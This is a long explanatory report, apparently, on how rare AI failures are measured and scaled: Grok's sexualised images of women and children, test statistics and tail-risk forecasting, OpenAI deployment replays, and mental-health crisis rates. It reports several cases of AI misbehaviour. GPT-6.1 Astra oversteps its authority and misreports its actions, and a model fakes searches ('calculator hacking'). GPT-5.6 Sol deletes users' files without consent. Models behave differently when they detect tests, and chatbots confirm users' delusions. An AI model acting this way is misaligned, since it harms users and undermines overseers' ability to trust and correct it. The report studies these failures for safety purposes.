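Journalists reported the problem within days. On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account that admitted "lapses in safeguards". A chatbot writes that account's posts, so this is weak evidence that xAI's staff had accepted the problem. X itself promised action against illegal content the next day. It limited the feature to paying users on 9 January (Conger and colleagues give 8 January) and added technical limits on edits that undress real people on 14 January. At the average rates in the two estimates, each day of delay before the first limit added between 200,000 and 270,000 sexualised images.

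The paid-only limit reduced the number of images considerably, but subscribers could still make them. On the day the limit took effect, CIR's analysts found, within 15 minutes, two workarounds that people were using to create sexual images of children. After 14 January, Grok's account on X mostly stopped producing bikini pictures but still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

X had also restricted only one of several ways to make these images with Grok. Grok's website and separate app still allowed sexual images, and CIR found that the website required no login. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that Apple and Google kept the app in their stores, although they had removed similar "nudifying" apps by other developers. The limits did not affect images that users had already published. On 15 January, 29 percent of the sexualised images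 of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, and some images stayed available at their direct web addresses even after the posts were gone.

Fontana and colleagues studied X afterwards, collecting about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. In about 50,000 of these, Grok had made an image that the researchers could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 cases in which a user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, or about 3 percent of the image conversations. The user claimed to be the person in the picture in only 57 of the confirmed cases, though the researchers caution that this does not prove the others lacked consent.

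The 65 percent and 3 percent figures don't show how much the limits cut abuse, because Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled, whereas the January estimates included any picture that looked sexual. In their data, the remaining demand was concentrated, with nine users accounting for a fifth of the confirmed cases. X could therefore have prevented many of these cases by suspending a few accounts, at least until those people opened new ones.

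Governments responded at different speeds. Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok within weeks. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation in January and by October was deciding whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The same article cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images when users said that the subject had not consented. British law appears to cover Grok inside a social network but not on its own website, according to CIR. In July the member of parliament Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, as Stanciuc reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026).

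The European Union's Digital Services Act already required very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, including before a rollout, and to reduce them. On 26 January, the European Commission announced that it would examine whether X had done this for Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to The Paypers, the investigation covers whether X submitted a specific risk assessment before it introduced Grok's functions. Vergnolle read the three annual risk reports X has produced under the act and found that none mentions Grok as a risk.

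A separate EU ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule before enforcing the one it already had. The Commission's investigation was still open that week, eleven months after X first restricted the feature.

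## Why testing and limited releases miss rare failures

A few minutes of testing would probably have exposed Grok's image problem, because sexualised pictures made up a large share of its output. A flaw that appears once in a million interactions is much harder to find. Developers test a model before release, and some release it to a small group first, but both steps usually cover far fewer interactions than one day of use after full release.

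### What a clean test result rules out

Suppose a model fails with probability p in each interaction, and one interaction has no effect on the next. The chance that a single interaction goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

chance of at least one failure in n interactions = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each test has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing a flaw, 10,000 tests have a 1 percent chance of exposing it. A million tests have a 63 percent chance, and three million have a 95 percent chance.

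A developer has usually run n tests without seeing a failure and wants to know how high the failure rate, p, could still be. Statisticians commonly answer with a 95 percent upper bound, the rate at which n tests would have only a 5 percent chance of producing no failures. At that rate, (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. When p is small, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

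| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows, at a billion interactions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Ten thousand tests without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of zero, but also with 300,000 failures a day. To rule out more than one failure a day, the developer would have to test as many interactions as its users produce in three days.

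Even these bounds are optimistic, because they assume that the person or program checking the answers catches every failure. If the checker misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. The bounds also assume that the tests are a random sample of what users will ask. Running one question 10,000 times reveals almost nothing about how often the model fails on other questions.

Engineers met the same problem with driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that such cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to provide clear statistical evidence of their safety. The rule of three gives the lower end of that range. At the time, about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a test fleet would need to drive some 275 million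 miles without a death to show that it was no more deadly. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are slightly safer than human drivers would take much longer, because testers would need to record enough fatal crashes to distinguish between two very low death rates.

Paddock told Automotive Fleet (*New testing methods urged for self driving cars*) that even 10 million miles of driving would not support statistical conclusions about safety. If self-driving cars covered that distance without a death, their death rate could still be 27 times that of human drivers, by the rule of three.

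AI developers can run a million tests far more cheaply than a carmaker can drive a million miles. But they replace their models often, and clean results for one version do not guarantee anything about the next.

### Forecasting from near misses

A standard test records only whether each answer was bad. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, get more information from the same queries by estimating each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a bad answer. This probability can be well above zero even if the model refused the query during the test. The researchers estimate it by submitting the query many times and counting the bad answers. For one specific bad answer, they can use a method that takes less compute and calculate the chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of that answer.

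They use these probabilities to forecast several kinds of risk. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, roughly the success rate of the best attack that anyone will try. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer if users submit each of the n queries once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula without the assumption that every query is equally risky. The total risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous. If 500,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 99 percent.

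To forecast the worst query among many from a test of only a few hundred, the researchers first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, 1 percent has a score of −1.5, and 50 percent has a score of 0.4. This conversion allows the use of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution. They justify this partly by analogy with how steadily language models improve with more training, which they offer as intuition rather than proof.

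Let S be the share of queries that score higher than some value x. In the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of S is close to a straight line:

log S = ax + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and then extend the line. Among n queries, the highest score should be near the value that only one query in n exceeds. Call that value Q. There S is 1/n, and log(1/n) is −log n, so:

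−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b) / a

The paper prints the last line with a minus sign before b, but the line above it implies a plus sign. The appendix also supports the plus sign. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, it gives a slope of −1/β and an intercept of μ/β, and substituting these into the corrected formula gives the expected Q = μ + β log n. The forecasts were accurate enough to suggest that the mistake is only in the printed formula. Finally, p = exp(−exp(−Q)) converts the score back into a probability.

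Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the highest elicitation probability is 1 percent and the tenth highest is 0.1 percent. A line through just those two points has a = −5.68 and b = −15.58. It predicts that the worst query will succeed 4.6 percent of the time in a set of 10,000, 12 percent in a set of 90,000, and 26 percent in a set of a million. With the sign as printed, the forecast for 90,000 queries would be 99 percent.

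### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 subjects, such as how to make a particular chemical weapon or grow a dangerous pathogen. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both that had not yet been trained as assistants. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared each forecast with the true value. Their baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, while their own method fits a line to the highest ten.

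| | Straight-line method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, worst-query risk | about 50-fold | about 240-fold |
| Forecasts that were too low, worst-query risk | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, share of queries above a set risk | about 6-fold | about 4,500-fold |
| Average error, aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | about 20-fold | about 300-fold |

The straight-line forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. When it used 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000, it was that accurate 86 percent of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they falsely reassure developers, and the straight-line method made about half as many of them.

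An average error of 50-fold seems inconsistent with 72 percent of forecasts falling within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have been wrong by more than 2,000-fold on average. Many of these errors probably involved very small probabilities, because the average gap between forecast and truth was less than two percentage points. A developer still cannot know in advance whether its own forecast is badly wrong.

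A fit to ten points also depends heavily on luck. In the example above, if the best query had succeeded 0.5 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, the forecast for a million queries would drop from 26 percent to 9 percent.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which is only a stand-in for useful instructions. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and counted those that contained the keyword. They correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

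They also tested the method on ordinary use. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. But a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does with real tools.

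Jones and colleagues extrapolated to at most a thousand times the size of the test set. Going from a thousand tests to a billion daily interactions would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. They expect the trend to hold that far, but checking this would require generating millions or billions of queries. In one experiment, their forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

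Jones and colleagues built on a 2024 paper by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a model fed artificial prompts produces a particular token, when that token is too rare to find by ordinary sampling. In one of their techniques, importance sampling, they oversampled inputs that make the token more likely, then gave those inputs less weight to correct for the bias. Jones and colleagues extended the work from single tokens to broader kinds of behaviour.

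Several papers try to improve these estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of individual rare events, and its results could replace some of the repeated sampling that the straight-line method needs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) approaches severe behaviour in steps, using progressively higher thresholds of severity. This can greatly reduce the sampling needed. If a tenth of the cases at each threshold pass the next, six steps reach a one-in-a-million event. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains agents so that a small set of tasks gives a better forecast of their worst case.

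*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts of worst-query risk on unseen queries, but under easy conditions. It took 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions, 7,725 queries in total, and used a random 30 percent to predict the worst-query risk in the other 70 percent. Paraphrases of the same question were probably in both sets, and the unseen set was only slightly more than twice the size of the set used to make the forecast.

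### When real queries differ from test queries

All these forecasts assume that real queries come from the same distribution as test queries, only in greater number. This assumption fails when attackers study a model's refusals and change their wording, or when ordinary users try tasks with a more capable model that they would not have given the old one. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts. They suggest building test sets from past usage or a small public trial.

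OpenAI has since replayed real conversations with unreleased models on a large scale. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. Other models then search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers repeat the count on real traffic and compare the two counts.

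OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) applied this method to about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI recorded its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Among the 13 comparable kinds whose rates had changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of the change for 12. OpenAI's usual safety tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted it for 7. The median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5.

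For GPT-5.4 overall, however, the replays were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. Those are the categories a developer most needs to know about, but the developer does not know beforehand which they are.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. They attribute this mainly to differences between the replay software and the live system, and estimate that without those differences their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. For these releases, changes in what users asked therefore contributed less to the error than the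 software differences did. The researchers caution that this may not hold if a new model can do something its predecessors could not.

Replays are also harder to tell apart from real use than standard tests, which models can often recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 99 to 100 percent of standard test runs as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, standard tests could give misleadingly clean results however many the developer runs.

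The rule of three also applies to replays. OpenAI does not expect them to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure that rare could still occur up to 5,000 times daily. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of a million conversations. The study also left out conversations with attached files and all API traffic, so it could not have caught a flaw like the image bug that OpenAI fixed for API customers in September 2026.

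Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that have since changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When the imitating model had access to the original files and past tool responses, a model asked to tell the real run from the simulated one did little better than chance.

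OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation of this type for GPT-6 Astra, using more than 54,000 of its employees' programming tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence about behaviour common enough to be flagged, but a behaviour that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still happen once in every 18,000.

### A limited release as a larger test

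A limited release replaces simulated users with real ones. A flaw that causes one failure per million interactions has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in about three million interactions. In mid-2025, ChatGPT's weekly users sent an average of three to four prompts a day. At three prompts a day, a million users would reach three million interactions in one day, 100,000 users in ten days, and 10,000 users in 100 days.

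But the failure must also come to the provider's attention. Suppose that users report one failure in a hundred, and that the provider starts to investigate only after ten similar reports. The requirements then grow quickly:

| Outcome, with 95% probability | Interactions needed | Users needed for a ten-day trial |
|---|---|---|
| At least one failure happens | 3 million | 100,000 |
| A user reports at least one failure | 300 million | 10 million |
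| Users report at least ten failures | 1.6 billion | 52 million |

A trial with 52 million users is too large to count as a limited release. Automated monitoring can reduce these numbers considerably, but only for failures that the monitors can detect. A flaw that users enjoy can still pass, as the flattery in the GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's comparison tests.

Who takes part in a limited release matters as much as how many people do. A percentage ramp picks users at random, so their requests should resemble everyone else's. Many limited releases of powerful models go to chosen organisations instead. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to help them secure their software. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes similar programmes at OpenAI and Google.

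The main purpose of such a programme is to give defenders a head start over attackers, and it can do that without finding a single flaw in the model. It could still help find rare failures. Fifty organisations that each sent 10,000 automated requests a day would reach three million in six days, and security specialists may notice odd behaviour that ordinary users would miss. But nearly all the requests would concern software, so the trial would reveal little about how the model answers a teenager in distress or a patient asking about a drug dose.

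Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, about two months after the restricted release. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, it explained that it had added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The public therefore got a different system from the one the selected organisations had tried, and the added safeguards could have flaws of their own.

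The restricted stage can be much shorter. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to organisations in its Daybreak programme on 3 September 2026 and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and API developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days are enough to find a fault that affects one task in a thousand, but leave little time to investigate reports of rarer faults.

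### A flaw that testing caught

Later that month, OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor in tests of staying within its authority and accurately reporting its actions. It also sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe, according to the Wall Street Journal account that Pearl quotes.

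The new model was also less prone to "laziness", or giving up on a task too early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and having it persist with difficult tasks. A developer that measured only how many tasks the model finished might have counted the same behaviour as progress.

Tests are good at catching this kind of flaw if it is fairly common and the developer knows to look for it. Suppose one model oversteps its authority in 2 percent of tasks and the next does so in 4 percent. Two thousand tests of each model would show the difference clearly. If the rates were two in a million and four in a million, equally clear evidence would take about 20 million tests of each.

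The cancellation is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will act on a bad test result, but weak evidence that its tests would find a rare flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol, which deleted users' files without their consent in July, had much the same kind of fault and still reached the public. Outsiders also cannot tell how often testing succeeds, because a developer that finds a flaw early and retrains the model has little reason to announce it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

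## What rare failures add up to among hundreds of millions of users

After a release, a developer can measure what happens in real conversations instead of predicting it from tests. The best-known example is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

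| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 1.2 million | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, and mania is a state of abnormally high mood and energy. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* notes that the groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

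### Why the estimates are uncertain

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, checked them with outside clinicians, and used a detection system to flag conversations that matched. These conversations are so rare that false alarms can outnumber real cases. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

Suppose that 500 messages in a million express suicidal thoughts, and that a detector finds 450 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other messages, it adds about 1,000 false alarms, and the estimate is nearly three times the true number. If it wrongly flags only one in ten thousand, it adds about 100, and the estimate is only 10 percent too high. OpenAI could correct for false alarms if it knew precisely how common they were, but it did not publish an error rate.

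OpenAI was not yet searching for signs of distress when large numbers of users first began having disturbing conversations, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

### From a crisis to a harm

None of these percentages measures how often ChatGPT fails. Someone who describes a suicide plan and gets a careful reply with a helpline number is still part of the 0.15 percent. Estimating harm takes two more rates:

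people harmed in a week = weekly users × share at risk × bad-response rate × harm rate

The bad-response rate is the share of people at risk who get a bad response, and the harm rate is the share of those people whom the response harms.

OpenAI also reported that its updated GPT-5 model gave the desired response in 91 percent of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) took this to mean that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9 percent of the time. But OpenAI graded each response on several conditions, so a response could include a helpline number and still fail. Nor can the 9 percent be multiplied by 1.2 million to conclude that ChatGPT fails 108,000 people a week. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it says the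 error rates do not represent ordinary use. The 9 percent is also a share of conversations, and each of the 1.2 million people may have several in a week.

The hard tests are not even a reliable guide to how much a model has improved. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company released the updated model on 3 October and compared it with the version of 15 August:

| | Bad responses on hard tests, August version | Bad responses on hard tests, October version | Fall on hard tests | Estimated fall in real use |
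|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | 80% |

OpenAI published how much the rate of bad responses fell in real use, but not the rate itself. A 65 percent fall could be from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent. If those were shares of the 1.2 million people, 42,000 would still get a bad response each week in the first case and 4,200 in the second. Clinicians also disagreed at times about what counts as bad, giving the same judgment of a response 71 to 77 percent of the time.

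The harm rate is the least certain, because OpenAI cannot see what people do after they close the app. If 1 percent of the 1.2 million got a bad response and it harmed 1 percent of those people, 120 people would be harmed each week. If both rates were 10 percent, the number would be 12,000.

### OpenAI's updates in 2026

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) describes new tests that simulate long conversations. It also reports that a California court had combined several mental health lawsuits over ChatGPT into one proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. It gives no new estimate of how many users are in crisis. If the October 2025 shares still applied to 1.2 billion weekly users, about 1.8 million people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning and about 840,000 possible signs of psychosis or mania.

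In May OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones for a limited time. Without them, ChatGPT could miss the danger in a request that looks harmless unless it is read alongside an earlier conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50 percent in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39 percent in tests that ran across several conversations. These were again deliberately hard cases. OpenAI did not give the starting level, so a 50 percent improvement could mean going from 60 to 90 percent safe, or from 20 to 30 percent.

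Most earlier tests focused mainly on emergencies, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI built with more than 80 licensed experts, covers a wider range of mental health conversations.

OpenAI also now lets adults name a trusted contact, whom it may alert if its monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm. The contact has to accept an invitation first, so the feature helps only people who set it up in time. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reports that someone already in crisis may struggle with the setup.

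OpenAI promised to alert parents of teenage users. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent's account got an alert. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after the accounts are linked, so most of the tests may have ended too early. The testers say that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. A dozen accounts are enough to reveal a common failure, because if alerts worked on half of such accounts, there would be only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of all twelve failing.

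### Conversations that may mislead Claude's users

In the Anthropic study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for a less visible problem. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over their personal decisions. In the severe cases of distorted belief, Claude confirmed users' delusions, for example that government agencies were following them.

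A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations where the question hardly arises, such as most coding help. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from none to severe. Anthropic gives these rates per conversation:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
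| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

At 100 million conversations a day, a number the researchers assumed for illustration, about 76,000 would involve severe distortion of beliefs. That calculation assumes every chatbot behaves like Claude and has similar users, but about 40 percent of Claude conversations involve software development, where the problem is rare.

The severe rates also depend heavily on the classifier. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a moderate case rated as severe is also within one level. Moderate distortion of beliefs was about five times as common as severe distortion, so if the classifier rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the severe count.

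The study comes closer than OpenAI's estimates to measuring harm, because the researchers also looked for signs that users had acted on a conversation or regretted doing so. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and had taken distorted actions in 0.018 percent. The first figure is about a tenth of the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and the second is about a fiftieth of the share with similar potential to distort actions. Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound, since people who regret sending a message that Claude wrote may never return to say so.

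The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may not be the cause, because the increase was gradual and the people who leave ratings may have changed. The increase also appeared within the highest-risk topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain all of it. Users gave moderate and severe cases a thumbs up more often than average, so ratings are a poor way to find them.

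### Wrong answers in search summaries

Factual errors are much more common than crises. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, describes a test of Google's AI Overviews that the AI company Oumi ran at the Times's request. Oumi ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a standard set of factual questions, and used its own AI system to check the answers. The summaries were right 85 percent of the time in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model.

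News outlets turned this one result into very different totals:

| | TechSpot | Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews* |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate used | about 10% | 9% |
| Searches a year | 5 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Implied share of searches with a summary | all | half |
| Wrong summaries an hour | 57 million | 26 million |

The outlets disagreed mainly about how many summaries Google shows. Both also applied an error rate from test questions to everyday searches, much like the calculation behind the 108,000 figure for suicide. Google objected that the questions don't resemble what people search for and that some of the test's answers are wrong. The error rate for real searches could be higher or lower than 9 percent. The margin of error for a sample of 4,326 is only about one percentage point.

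Accuracy rose between the two tests, but the answers became harder to check. The share of correct summaries that linked to pages that did not fully support them rose from 37 percent in October to 56 percent in February.

### Converting between messages, conversations and people

The same failures produce different percentages depending on whether someone counts messages, conversations or user-weeks (one person's use over one week). This formula connects them:

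share of users affected in a week = failure rate per message × messages per user ÷ failures per affected user

Suppose a model fails on one message in a million, and each of its 1.2 billion weekly users sends 25 messages in five conversations of five. It then fails 30,000 times a week. How many people that affects depends on whether the failures are scattered or come in runs of five that fill a whole conversation:

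| | Scattered | In runs of five |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per message | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Rate per conversation | 5 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Rate per user-week | 25 in a million | 5 in a million |
| People affected in a week | 30,000 | 6,000 |

The same formula applies to OpenAI's estimates. In mid-2025, ChatGPT users sent an average of about 25 messages a week. OpenAI estimates that 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If those messages were spread randomly among users, about 0.25 percent of users would send at least one in a week. OpenAI puts the share at 0.07 percent, so each affected user must send three or four a week on average. For emotional attachment, the same calculation gives five messages per affected user. These figures are rough because OpenAI rounded its percentages. The calculation does not work for suicide, because OpenAI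 counted both explicit and implicit signs in messages but only explicit signs for users.

Weekly rates don't convert simply into yearly ones either. The total for a year would be 1.2 million people if the same 0.15 percent of users showed signs of suicidal planning every week, but 62 million if they were different people each week.

### Heavy users, long conversations and vulnerable people

An average failure rate understates the risk for people who use a chatbot most. Teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and under 2 percent use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). If 2 percent did that every day, their long sessions would account for about a quarter of teenagers' total time on it.

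The risk per message can also rise as a conversation goes on. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might give a helpline number when someone first mentions suicide, then many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. Short tests would miss this kind of failure, no matter how many a developer ran. Two months after publishing this, OpenAI reported that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in a new set of hard, long conversations.

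The people most likely to get a bad response may also be the ones it can hurt most. In the Claude study, moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. It was also more common when the user seemed vulnerable, but the same model judged both the vulnerability and the potential for distortion from the same text, which may exaggerate the link. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) found that ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. Bad responses may have worsened users' moods, or distressed users may have been harder to answer well.

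### What the numbers would be without the chatbot

Any group of a billion people includes many in crisis, whatever software they use. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* cites an estimate that 23.4 percent of American adults had a mental illness in the past year. About 700,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users died by suicide at the worldwide rate, there would be about 1,300 such deaths among them in an average week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. A large number of users in crisis is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT causes crises. ChatGPT may also help some of these users, by responding at three in the morning or persuading them to call a helpline.

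This objection is right about the share of users at risk, but a chatbot response that encourages someone's delusion is still a failure, even if the person was ill before the conversation began. The objection does make the net effect uncertain, because nobody knows how many people the good responses help.

Other statistics also lack a comparison. The Decoder points out that Oumi did not test whether ordinary search results would have given people better answers than Google's summaries. OpenAI reports that nearly half of teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break stopped chatting within five minutes, but many of them might have stopped without it.

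Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't would not show what effect chatbots have, since people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. A randomised trial would avoid this problem. A provider could measure the effect of a new safeguard with an A/B test, asking consenting users in both groups some weeks later how they are. To measure the effect of chatbots themselves, researchers could ask a random half of a group of volunteers to stop using them for a month, with human support available to everyone.

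Deaths are too rare to be the main outcome of such a trial. Detecting a 10 percent rise in suicides among ordinary users would require following roughly 18 million people in each group for a year. Milder outcomes are more practical. If 10 percent of at-risk users in one group needed emergency care and 9 percent in the other, a trial with about 14,000 people in each group could usually detect the difference.

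## How flaws pass through APIs, and what version pinning changes

OpenAI's and Anthropic's estimates of rare failures come from their own chat products. Many people use the same models through other companies' software, where neither the user nor the model's provider can see every step between a question and its answer.

### One request, there and back

Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy's website whether two medicines are safe together. The pharmacy's application adds its standing instructions and the customer's prescription record, then sends everything to a cloud company that resells access to several models. One of these models writes an answer, which returns by the same route. The application reads the answer and shows the customer either a warning or a green tick.

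| Stage | How a flaw can enter | What can stop or hide it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application sends the request | Bad instructions or an incomplete prescription record | The application can refuse risky questions | The pharmacy |
| The cloud company passes it on | A switch to a different version | The cloud company's own filters | The cloud company, and the pharmacy if the cloud company tells it |
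| The model answers | A fault in the weights or the software around them | The provider's safety classifiers | The provider, which may not know what the pharmacy does with the answer |
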